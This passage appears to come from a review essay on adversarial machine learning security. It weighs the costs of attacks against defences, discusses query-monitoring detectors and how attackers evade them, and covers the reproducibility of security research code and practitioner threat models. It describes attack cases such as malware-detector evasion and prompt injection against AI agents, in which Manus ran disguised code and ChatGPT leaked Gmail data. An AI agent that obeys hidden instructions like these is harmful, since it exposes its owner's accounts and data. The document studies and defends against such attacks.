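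The result changes completely if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. In the 95% example, if an attack costs ten times as much, the robust model breaks even at an accuracy of about 86%. If it costs a hundred times as much, 47% is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. An honest customer who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it out of reach. Their advice therefore depends less on the formula than on their judgement that attacks are rare, which they give for nine situations:

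| Attack | Attacker can only query the model | Attacker knows part of it | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that good tools already exist, such as differential privacy, which adds noise to a model's answers so they reveal little about any one person. "Impractical" means an attacker who could learn so much would probably have an easier way to do harm. For example, someone able to alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

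For the remaining case, evasion by attackers with limited knowledge, Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card for access, adding hand-written rules, and retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which gives an upper bound on the rate of successful attacks.

### Four attacks and their remedies

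Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. In one, researchers sent sentences to a translation service, collected the translations and trained a copy that performed as well as the original. Raff and colleagues see no need for a defence, because the attack covered only one pair of languages. Such services support more than 100 languages, and so about 5,000 pairs, and a competitor that wanted to match them might as well build its own translator.

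This applies to a rival who wants the whole product, but someone who wants a single valuable language pair needs to run the attack only once. Attackers can also use a copy to prepare another attack, as a different case on the list shows. The email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers trained a copy on those scores, then used it to find emails that got past the real model. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the attack left other parts of Proofpoint's system untouched, but their source for this is Proofpoint's own security notice.

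Their argument is much stronger for a tax fraud in China that brought in $77 million. The tax system used face recognition to confirm people's identities. Two fraudsters took photographs of other people, animated them with a deepfake app, and fed the resulting video into the system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. A model that resisted small pixel changes would hardly have helped, because the faces belonged to the people whose identities the fraudsters had stolen. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing invoices.

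Raff and colleagues' main exception is Cylance's malware detector. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, found the text it used to recognise trusted programs, and added that text to malicious files, which the detector then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies, because Cylance sold the product to home users and anyone could study a copy.

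This exception involves an attacker with full knowledge, which the table labels impractical, but it applies more widely than that label suggests. Raff and colleagues explain that the labels describe an average company, but attackers can easily get this knowledge from any company that ships its model inside a product or, like Gmail with Magika, uses published parameters. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build on. They want everyone else to include robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in if a company improves only its other defences.

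### Assumptions that favour the attacker

Research papers seldom include ordinary system safeguards. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, by four researchers at IBM and Stony Brook University, attributes this to a double standard. Reviewers accept attacks that assume access to the model, unlimited queries and no monitoring, but they expect a defence to withstand every attack, including those not yet invented, and to do so inside the model. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs.

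Their main example is a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee looks at a patient's record without permission and makes other requests to hide this from a detection model. The paper assumes the employee knows the model and at least part of the hospital's access log. One week of the log held about 82,500 requests, so knowing 30% of it means knowing nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140. That is probably too low, since one patient can generate many requests, but even ten times as many would fall far short of 25,000. Technical staff might have the necessary access, but they could bypass the detector instead.

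The same four researchers tested what happens when someone is watching. They ran Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, against their adversarially trained classifier 100 times. It always succeeded, after about 72 queries on average. They then added a detector that raised an alarm whenever a query closely resembled one of the previous 50, and the attack succeeded only 13 times. (They also tried a gradient attack, which succeeded seven times, but this means less because an attacker who had the model could prepare the image on another computer.)

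Attackers can adapt to this defence too. When the attack sent 35 harmless queries between its own, it succeeded 23 times, and the researchers report almost complete success with longer gaps. They reply that waiting slows the attacker and that guessing the gap wrongly sets off the alarm. This is reasonable, but it means that monitoring delays attackers rather than stopping them. The experiment also shows why safeguards outside the model need adaptive testing too.

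The complaint about reviewers is harder to accept in full. The paper cites a defence rejected in 2020 after a reviewer suspected that it only hid its gradients but presented no attack that broke it. That must be frustrating, but reviewers had good reason for suspicion after so many defences had failed this way, and Sabre later passed review with the same kind of flaw. The better remedy is probably to let designers claim less. A paper that claims only to make attacks harder, and measures by how much, shouldn't have to show that the defence is unbreakable.

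Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). The team, most of them at Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. They found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate wouldn't have fixed them. They also found that attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter. The team therefore suggested that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a bank card locks after several wrong PINs.

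### Weighing a defence against the loss

A company still has to decide which safeguards are worth buying. Apruzzese and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they call cost-driven threat modelling. It has three steps:

1. Compare what an attack would cost the attacker with what it would bring in. A cheap attack with a large reward is very likely, and an expensive one with a small reward is unlikely.
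2. Combine this likelihood with the damage to the defender to get the risk. The attacker's gain and the defender's loss can be very different, so each needs its own estimate.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a defence, including staff time and upkeep. A cheap defence against a high risk is worth having, an expensive one against a low risk is not, and the cases in between need judgement.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers, 27% of which did not mention costs. The others often left out human effort, which the reviewers suggest estimating, imperfectly, from the time it took to write the code.

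Suppose a company believes that it has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $500,000. Its expected loss is

$$0.02\times \$500{,}000=\$10{,}000\text{ a year}.$$

Suppose a successful attack would cause a $500,000 loss. A defence that costs $40,000 a year and works perfectly is worth buying only if the chance of such an attack is above 8% a year. At 20%, for example, the expected annual loss without the defence is $100,000.

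Few defences work perfectly, so the company should really count only the loss that the defence prevents. At a 20% chance, a defence that stops half of the attacks saves $50,000 and is still worth $40,000, but one that stops three in ten saves only $30,000 and isn't. At a 2% chance, a simple control that costs $3,000 and stops half of the attacks saves $5,000. This is why cheap controls tend to win when attacks are rare. It also shows why Carlini's kind of testing matters to a company that cares only about money, since a defence that really stops 5% of attacks is a bad purchase if the company paid for 60%. (An average also hides the possibility that a single loss could bankrupt a small company, which may then sensibly pay more.)

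This view implies that researchers should develop fewer new defences inside models and test whole systems more. Raff and colleagues complain that no benchmark or framework lets researchers study attacks and remedies across an entire system, and that such work has no natural place to be published. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* asks attack papers to explain how the attacker would get feedback and whether the attack depends on a larger security failure. Neither paper calls for an end to research on models. Raff and colleagues think it is valuable for understanding what models learn, but they don't expect it to do much for deployed products.

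### When the likelihood is a guess

This view is most vulnerable in its estimate of likelihood, on which the calculation depends. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings in their table come from their own judgement. Victims may not notice a successful evasion, and Apruzzese and colleagues found it extremely difficult to establish how an attacker had made a suspicious page, even when they could examine it.

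A company's own history doesn't help much either. In the example, the decision depends on whether the yearly chance of an attack is above or below 8%. A company that faces a 20% chance every year still has about a one-in-three chance of going five years without an attack. If it notices only half of all attacks, its chance of seeing none in five years rises to 59%. Seeing no attacks for five years is therefore weak evidence that the yearly chance is 2%.

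The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend can help a company estimate how often small, frequent attacks succeed. If the company carefully checks 3,000 random decisions and finds no successful attack, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of its decisions involve one. But such checks would probably miss a single attack that does enormous damage.

Likelihoods also change as attacks get cheaper. Language models can now write working attacks on published defences for a few dollars, and agents have improved on the best human-designed attack algorithms. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents with hidden instructions. In September 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Spain's data protection agency had announced what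 it called the country's first data breach powered by an AI agent. The agent in that case was the attacker's tool, not the victim, and one breach is weak evidence about costs, but an estimate of likelihood from 2023 clearly needs revising.

### Agents that read other people's text

Raff and colleagues wrote mainly about classifiers and similar models, where the effect of a mistake depends entirely on what the rest of the system does with it. An agent based on a language model can read an email from a stranger and then use its owner's accounts, which increases both the attacker's possible gain and the owner's possible loss. Attacks may also be easy to repeat, because an attacker can send the same text to a million people.

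Owners are already granting the necessary permissions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. The article describes how researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent they had connected to Gmail. Manus recognised their first hidden instructions as malicious. The researchers then disguised harmless code in an unusual format, and Manus ran it while trying to decode the email, warning the owner only afterwards. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

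TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a more elaborate attack by Check Point Research. ChatGPT runs code in containers that are supposed to be isolated from one another, but those belonging to different accounts could all leave notes on the same internal service. An attacker could leave instructions there and use a shared conversation to make the victim's ChatGPT look for them. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched data from the victim's Gmail and left it where the attacker could collect it, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has blocked this method.

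Other reports support this conclusion. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) claims that xAI's Grok decrypted encrypted instructions by itself and that these made it leak complete chat histories without the user clicking on anything. Adversa AI sells security for agents, so its claim deserves some caution until others confirm it.

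These are demonstrations by researchers and security companies, so they show what attackers could do, not how often criminals do it. Raff and colleagues account for such cases with a category for attacks that outsiders report and the company then fixes, and they put the Cylance attack in it. They also list prompt injection by someone who knows only part of the system among the realistic attacks in their table.

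The 2023 argument therefore holds only in part for agents in 2026. It remains plausible for a model that sorts a company's internal documents and never processes text from outsiders. But the claim that there is no immediate need to worry about attacks no longer seems defensible for an agent that reads outside messages and can spend money or send files, even though nobody can reliably estimate how likely an attack is.

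The preference for safeguards outside the model is much better supported. Check Point's attack depended on a shared service that OpenAI could close off without changing the model. Manus could have required its owner's approval before running any code from an email, whether or not it recognised the code as malicious. Defences that rely on the model or a filter to recognise an attack have a poor record, and "The Attacker Moves Second" reports twelve that were broken. In Microsoft's email contest, attackers had to get the assistant to send a message to their address. A rule that let the assistant write only to people its user had written to before would have blocked that message, however persuasive the attacker's email was.

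Such a rule would also stop the assistant from answering a new customer. Raff and colleagues admit that their safeguards create friction, which can defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Owners who must approve every action may start approving without reading. Companies will therefore probably let agents act on some of what strangers write, and in those cases the model's robustness still matters.

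## Does releasing code make results trustworthy?

Carlini could trace Sabre's failure to a single line of code because its designers had released their implementation. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only about half of the 88 papers they reviewed came with source code. They would like more papers to include code, but released code makes a robustness claim more trustworthy only if it runs and somebody uses it to look for mistakes.

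### How much code there is, and how much of it runs

For *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani (2026) collected 1,388 packages of research code from papers published between 2023 and 2025 at the four leading security conferences: 510 from USENIX Security, 418 from ACM CCS, 279 from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and 181 from NDSS. By year, 399 were from 2023, 506 from 2024 and 483 from 2025. Rani started with records of 2,268 papers and could download code for about 61% of them. The records may not cover every paper, so this isn't quite a release rate. The papers also span all of computer security, so the figure can't be compared directly with the half that Apruzzese and colleagues found.

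Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) at the University of Florida ran the largest check of whether such code works. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, they examined 744 papers published at the same four conferences between 2013 and 2022. They included any paper whose authors had trained and evaluated their own model, so only part of the sample is about adversarial machine learning. The work took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing.

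The team looked for each paper's code in the paper itself, through search engines and on the authors' websites. When they found some, they followed the instructions and spent up to an hour fixing whatever went wrong. If they had to train a model, they stopped after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the reported figure. When attempts at the same package differed, they kept the most favourable outcome.

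| | Papers | Share of all 744 papers | Share of the 298 with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code available | 298 | 40% | 100% |
| Code ran | About 130 | 18% | 44% |
| Code ran and results matched | About 60 | 8% | 20% |

(The paper gives the share that ran as 44% in one place and 42% in another. Its counts for the separate conferences add up to 302 packages instead of 298, which is probably why Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, quote 46%.)

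"Did not run" means that an outsider couldn't get the code working in about an hour. Someone with a week, or with the authors' help, would do better, so 44% is a lower bound on how much of the code can work. But an hour may be a realistic limit for a researcher who wants to try a new attack on ten old defences.

Most of the failures had mundane causes, most often other software that had changed since publication. Some packages lacked data or called missing functions. One had more than 70 files, no instructions, and a commented-out main program. Another was supposed to demonstrate a gain in performance but only printed "DONE!". Only 17% of the packages included a trained model. This matters for robustness because a retrained model may differ from the one in the paper. Outsiders often couldn't rebuild the work from the text either, since 267 of the 744 papers left out the model's settings entirely.

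Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, ran into similar trouble with VeriGauge, a toolkit that compares methods for proving that a classifier is robust. Rerunning the code for a proof should confirm more than rerunning an attack, because a proof covers every allowed change. But several of the required software packages had disappeared or no longer worked, and the toolkit needed versions of Python and TensorFlow that current systems don't offer. It also couldn't use the team's new graphics card, so they found an older computer with the same model of card the original researchers had used. The tests then ran out of memory. When the team set aside 64 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, the program tried to allocate 18.5 gigabytes on a graphics card that had eight.

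Moulton and colleagues eventually got 16 of the original tests to run, more or less. They also compared the accuracy of five models on handwritten digits with the published figures. Three were within one percentage point, but one model scored 28% instead of 35.87%, and they conclude that the original study has a serious reproducibility problem. That seems too harsh, because all five of their figures are whole percentages, which suggests that they tested 100 images, and chance alone could produce an eight-point gap with so few. The published figures also measure accuracy on unaltered images, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes any proof of robustness.

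### What a badge certifies

Conferences have tried to improve matters through artifact evaluation. After a conference accepts a paper, the authors may submit their code and data to a committee of volunteers, who follow the instructions and see what happens. The committee plays no part in deciding which papers the conference accepts. Under the ACM's scheme, it can award three badges:

- "Artifacts Available" means that the material is online.
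- "Artifacts Functional" means that the code runs with minimal changes and has adequate documentation.
- "Results Reproduced" means that an independent team obtained the results the paper claims.

At USENIX Security in 2022, authors submitted material for 114 papers. The committee judged the material available for 107 papers and functional for 98, and judged the results reproduced for 65.

None of these badges requires the committee to try a different attack, so the hypothetical classifier whose accuracy fell from 60% to 5% under an adaptive attack could earn all three.

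Badges can also go out of date. Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 of the papers submitted to the 2022 committee and agreed with its badges for 15. Most disagreements arose because software had changed or because the committee had access to files that the public couldn't open.

Even code that still runs may be hard to build on. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 packages from two conferences, all of which held the top badge. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), an article from USC's Information Sciences Institute publicising the study, reports significant room for improvement. This is a particular problem for robustness research, because designing an adaptive attack requires taking the code apart and changing it.

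It is uncertain whether committees lead to better code. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068) between the share of papers with code before 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee, and the share from 2020 onwards. But this was a weak test of the committee's effect, because the comparison covered all four conferences and the other three had no committee in those years. It also measured only whether code was available. At USENIX Security, code that went through the committee seemed to run more often than code that didn't, though there were too few papers for a statistical test.

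In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, the same group (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four smaller conferences. Two of these, ACSAC and WiSec, had introduced committees in 2017, earlier than the conferences in the group's previous study. Only 28.9% of the papers came with code or data, and 3.9% had material that reproduced their results. WiSec did about as well as the two conferences without committees. At ACSAC, over 90% of the packages went through the committee, and these were more likely to run than the rest. A committee may therefore help where most authors use it, though the study can't rule out that authors with tidy code are more likely to volunteer.

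### Mistakes that a rerun repeats

Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect faulty code that leads to a false claim. Arp, Quiring and others catalogued ten common mistakes in security research that uses machine learning and recorded which of them occurred in 30 papers. Heye and colleagues, who reuse this collection, mention sampling bias, tests confined to the laboratory and the base rate fallacy. The last of these is easy to illustrate. Suppose a malware detector catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half the test files are malicious, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one file in 1,000 is malicious, as might be the case on a company's network, the share falls to

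$$\frac{0.001\times 0.99}{0.001\times 0.99+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 9\%.$$

Even if the code reproduced the 99%, the detector would still be useless to the company. A reader can spot this mistake without the code if the paper describes the test files. Other mistakes are visible only in the code, such as the incorrect gradient computation in Sabre's attack.

### Automated checks and signed results

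Checking code takes so much labour that several researchers have proposed automating parts of it. Heye and colleagues built three tools around language models. The first uses a paper's text and instructions to estimate whether its results are reproducible. The second is an agent that installs the code in an isolated environment, reads the error messages and tries to fix the errors. The third looks for signs of the mistakes that Arp and others catalogued.

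The agent set up 28% of the packages that people had got running. This is useful because each success saves a volunteer tedious work, and each failure leaves a log of what went wrong. The other figures are harder to interpret. The tools together classified over 72% of papers correctly as reproducible or not, but among the 744 papers in the Florida audit, always answering "not reproducible" would have been right 92% of the time. The third tool detected seven of the mistakes with high accuracy, though 30 papers is a small collection for testing that. The agents in *Claudini* and AutoAdvExBench try to break defences, which none of these three tools does. That problem is more important for robustness claims, but the attacking agents also need code that runs, so combining the two kinds of agent would make sense.

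Another proposal targets invented or altered results. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that a committee checks whether code can produce results, not whether it produced the numbers in the paper, so an author could submit working code and report figures from a different, luckier run.

One proposal is to have an independent program monitor the experiment as it runs. It would record digital fingerprints of the code, settings and output, along with the reported numbers and the computer's activity. A separate service would then sign the record with a key that the experimenters don't have, so that any later change to a number would be detectable. The program would never read the training data, so the scheme could be used for confidential work.

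Keita and Homan, who built and promote such a system, K-Veritas, acknowledge that it has gaps. Authors can still run experiments outside the program and hide the bad ones, and someone who controls the operating system can feed it false information. For adversarial machine learning, the bigger limitation is that most false robustness claims came from honest runs of weak attacks. Sabre's faulty evaluation could have received a valid signature. Signed records would be most useful for language models behind changing commercial products, where nobody can rerun the experiment later and readers have to trust the reported output.

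Released code can also be unsafe to run. Rani scanned the 1,388 packages with standard tools, which produced 132,431 warnings. Many were harmless in context, but 44.8% of the warnings that Rani reviewed were relevant to security. The most widespread type, found in 611 packages, concerned loading data from untrusted files in ways that may let a malicious file run commands. Another warning concerned a tool that passes a user's text straight to the operating system, which is fine when the researcher types the text but dangerous if someone turns the tool into a public service. The 44.8% is a share of warnings, not of packages, and it doesn't measure whether the scientific results are correct. Still, it gives committees a good reason to run unfamiliar code in isolation.

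### DeepSec and the case for a just culture

Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that many researchers withhold code because they fear criticism. They therefore call for a just culture, which treats mistakes as lessons. A blame culture, which tries to prevent mistakes by threatening people's reputations, may make researchers more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide their code.

Their example is DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences that appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Its designers wanted to replace scattered, incompatible tests with a common set of implementations. Carlini published a critique the same year. He objected that DeepSec tested defences with adversarial examples made for undefended models, implemented some attacks and defences incorrectly, and averaged each defence's results over many attacks. Suppose a classifier keeps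 90% accuracy under each of four attacks and 10% under a fifth. The average is 74%, but a real attacker would choose the fifth attack, so robust accuracy is at most 10%.

Readers could have noticed the averaging from the paper alone, but they needed the code to find the incorrect implementations. Apruzzese and colleagues credit DeepSec's designers with releasing the code when fear of criticism might have stopped them. The paper stayed in the conference proceedings, and researchers learned something about how to test defences.

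This is a good argument for treating people decently when they release flawed code, and the case shows that critics can do so while still criticizing the work harshly. It is less clear whether fear explains much of the missing code. Apruzzese and colleagues call this a conjecture, and the Florida audit doesn't settle it, since 243 of the 269 papers whose authors had collected data but not made it available gave no reason. Some researchers may be afraid, but others probably just don't want to spend a week cleaning up code after the conference has accepted their paper. A just culture would do little to change the second group's behavior, because they need time, money or a requirement to release their code.

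Critics can examine a defence much more easily if its code is public, so defences with released code are likely to be refuted more often than those without. The absence of a refutation is therefore not evidence that a defence works if nobody outside the team that built it has been able to run it.

### When researchers have good reasons to withhold

Some code and data can't be made public. Of the papers in the Florida audit that withheld data, 7% said it was sensitive, for example because it identified people, and 3% said it was proprietary. Researchers at companies may not own their code, and others may hope to start a business with it. Olszewski and colleagues themselves couldn't republish the 298 packages, partly because of the licences.

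Researchers may also worry that releasing code will help attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues note that opening up a system exposes more of it to attack. This worry is most justified when the code attacks a product that the company hasn't fixed yet, and delaying the release until the fix would usually address it. There is little reason to worry about releasing a defence that is claimed to withstand a perfect-knowledge attacker, since that attacker is assumed to have the code already. If a team can't safely publish the code for such a defence, it should make a weaker claim about what the defence withstands.

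Authors who have to withhold one part of their work can still release others. If they can't share their data, they can still describe the model's settings and training in full, which takes one table in an appendix. They may also be able to share the trained model, although it can sometimes reveal its training data. For two of the USENIX Security papers in the Florida sample, researchers shared sensitive user data with only the evaluation committee. Authors can also publish the outputs of a component that has to stay private, as Microsoft did with Prompt Shield.

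The most valuable thing to share about a defence is whatever lets an outsider attack it. If the code has to stay private, the designers could let others submit inputs and see the outputs. This is much weaker than releasing the model, because an outsider can't compute gradients or find the cause of a suspicious result. But a successful attack made this way would refute the claim that the defence is robust just as firmly. Authors should also state what they withheld and why, as Olszewski and colleagues recommend.

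### Who gains from a defence that others can check

A team that publishes an attack risks little by releasing its code, since the code shows that the attack works, but releasing the code for a defence helps critics refute it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the whole field rewards attacks too much. It blames the double standard in reviewing that *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes, as well as the demand for novelty, which an attack paper can often meet with one new failure.

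Together, 16 review articles cite 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. Attack papers make up a larger share at security conferences and journals (189 attacks to 90 defences) than at AI venues (332 to 297), and defences outnumber attacks at some leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR.

The overall ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. Adding up the separate counts for the 16 reviews, with duplicates left in, gives 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Removing one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Removing a review of certified robustness instead raises it to 1.92. The difference between security and AI venues is probably more informative, because it suggests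 that the preferences of peer reviewers and editors affect the ratio, although the choice of reviews could affect that comparison too.

The paper considers two objections. The first is that a young field should produce more attacks, because researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. The paper replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples and membership inference for years, and the gap widened as the field grew. The second objection is that good defences already exist but are too slow, costly or awkward for companies to use, so more papers wouldn't help. The paper accepts this for some areas and broadens its request to include engineering, benchmark maintenance and ways for companies to share what they have learned.

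The paper doesn't propose specific incentives and leaves their design as an open question. Rewarding researchers for the number of defence papers they publish would be a mistake, given how many published defences have failed. It would be better to reward them for having their defences seriously attacked by others and reporting the outcome, including a drop in robustness from 60% to 20%. Conferences could also give credit for re-evaluating a single defence. Both rewards would reduce the disadvantage of releasing code.

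### What would show that release improves defences

Released code lets outsiders confirm how a team got its result, find errors and build an attack against the defence as its designers implemented it. Rerunning the code can't show that the defence is robust, however many people do it, and somebody still has to mount the attack.

Releasing code probably leads to better defences, because other researchers learn from the failures and designers may test more carefully if they expect scrutiny. But the audits measured whether code was available and whether it ran, not whether the defences withstood attacks. Comparing published defences with and without code wouldn't show whether release improves them, because careful teams may be more willing to release code, and outsiders can't properly test defences without it.

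A large conference could run an experiment to test whether the prospect of publicity makes designers more careful. Every team submitting a defence would put its code and trained model in a sealed archive. When teams registered, the organisers would tell a random half that their material would become public with the paper, and the other half that it would stay sealed for two years. An independent group would then attack all the defences with the same budget and access, without knowing which half each belonged to. If the prospect of publicity does make designers more careful, the claims in the first half should hold up better. The organisers could also record how soon outsiders found flaws in each half, and whether later defences that built on the public ones did better.

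If 80% of the claims in the sealed half fail badly and release would reduce this to 60%, the organisers would need about 80 defences in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Apruzzese and colleagues found only 24 papers on defences in three years of the four main security conferences, so a machine learning conference would be a better place to run the experiment. Automated attacks could do some of the testing for a few dollars per defence, but experts would have to examine the defences that survived.

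USENIX Security now requires authors to release their material, so researchers could run a cheaper study by attacking defences published there before and after the rule took effect. They could then compare the change in results with the change at conferences that had no such rule. They would need to persuade the people who wrote the older papers to share code that was never public, and some of it will no longer run.

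## Which attackers should a defence be tested against?

Anyone who retests a published defence has to decide how much the attacker may know. In most of the 24 defence papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, the designers assumed an attacker who knows everything. Researchers who favour this assumption argue that companies can't count on keeping a design secret, and that testers who don't know how a defence works will miss many of its flaws. Others reply that real attackers seldom know so much, and that a defence against more likely attackers deserves publication even if it would fail against one who knows everything.

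### Secret keys and secret designs

The argument against secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key much more easily than the whole system. A company that relies on keeping its filter's design secret has the same problem, because a former employee or anyone who takes the product apart can permanently expose the design.

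The argument about hidden flaws rests on experience. Attackers did better against the language-model defence MELON, for example, once they knew its design.

Apruzzese and colleagues published part of their discussion with the paper's anonymous reviewers. One reviewer accepted that attackers with perfect knowledge are rare but distinguished two kinds of defence. The reviewer considered it reasonable to claim that a defence holds up when the attacker can only send queries, but objected as unreasonable to defences that "only work because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing".

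Apruzzese and colleagues agreed with the distinction and added that it would be good if every defence withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge. But they complained that reviewers may reject a paper just because it assumes an attacker with imperfect knowledge, even when its authors can show that such an attacker is likely.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Two companies each run an image classifier as a web service. The first returns only a label and allows each customer 20 queries a day. The second secretly shrinks every picture to an unusual size before classifying it. Suppose attacks on them succeed at these rates:

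| What the attacker has | Query limit | Secret shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only, without knowing the defence | 10% | 10% |
| Queries only, knowing the defence | 12% | 80% |
| The model itself, knowing the defence | 95% | 95% |

The two defences look equally good against an attacker who knows nothing about them, and equally bad against one who has the model. They differ only when the attacker knows the design but has to attack through queries. The usual choice between "black-box" and "white-box" testing leaves out this case, and without it a paper can't show which kind of defence it describes.

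Another reviewer asked whether attackers with different amounts of expertise need different threat models. Apruzzese and colleagues answered that they don't, and that a paper should assume the attacker is an expert in every component they know about. A designer may therefore assume that the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, but not that the attacker is unskilled.

For some attacks, the attacker's knowledge may matter less than researchers used to think. Apruzzese and colleagues cite Song and Mittal's finding that the gap between the accuracy of white-box and black-box attacks is much smaller than earlier estimates. Where the gap is small, a designer gains little by assuming a weaker attacker.

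### What practitioners have told researchers

In studies published between 2020 and 2023, many of the people who run machine learning systems had hardly considered which attackers they face, though they should be well placed to say.

Kumar and others spoke to 28 organisations for a 2020 study. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models, and that they worried mainly about poisoning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues add in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure such systems. In 2021, Boenisch and others reported low awareness among 72 participants, one of whom had "never thought about securing" a model. The participants put working features ahead of security.

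In a 2022 study, Bieringer and others interviewed developers at small companies and found that many confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. About a third felt insecure about attacks on models. In the same year, Kathrin Grosse and others released a survey of 139 practitioners, a few of whom reported real cases of evasion or poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the respondents' general attitude to countermeasures as "Why do so?"

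Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, tried to find out why companies don't adopt defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and paid $89 for 90 minutes. The researchers asked about ordinary work first and avoided mentioning security, to see whether participants would raise it themselves. They found three kinds of barrier:

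- Participants had little reason to learn about these attacks. Their employers almost never required it, and most of the material was in research papers.
- They couldn't assess the risk. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for them.
- Their companies weren't organised for it. Nobody clearly had responsibility for defending the model, machine learning and security teams seldom talked to each other, and defences ready for production were hard to find.

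Mink and colleagues' 21 interviews were enough for their purpose, which was to discover barriers rather than measure how common each one is. But several participants forecast sales or predicted house prices, and it isn't obvious who would want to attack those models. Some of the neglect may therefore have been sensible, although any participant who hadn't assessed the risk couldn't have known that.

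These studies support the case for limited-knowledge testing less than they might seem to. They show that practitioners gave attacks on models a low priority, which could mean that such attacks are rare or that nobody was looking for them.

They also say little about language models, and later studies have only begun to fill the gap. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports on 25 interviews with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for intrusions. The researchers chose open-ended interviews because it was unclear whether these teams used language models at all. They list six earlier studies of such teams, of which only two covered generative AI, both within a single organisation. Everyone they interviewed already had experience with language models, so the sample can't show how widely security teams use them.

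The survey by Kakkad and colleagues is smaller still, with 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. It took ten minutes. Participants with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models (p = 0.017 for education and 0.035 for work experience), while a background in machine learning had no significant effect. This fits the earlier interviews, but the team ran six such comparisons. A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither security result meets.

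### Six attacks and 271 practitioners

Practitioners can describe who has access to their models more reliably than they can describe their attackers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) therefore checked the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks by asking practitioners whether outsiders could get the access each attack requires. They took typical figures for these requirements from existing reviews of the research.

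The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions and ran from April to July 2023. The team recruited unpaid respondents through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and didn't invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered every question. Just over half had models in production, and about three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America.

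About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs but gave them no other access. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access, and another quarter didn't answer all the relevant questions. Only 1.8% made everything available.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
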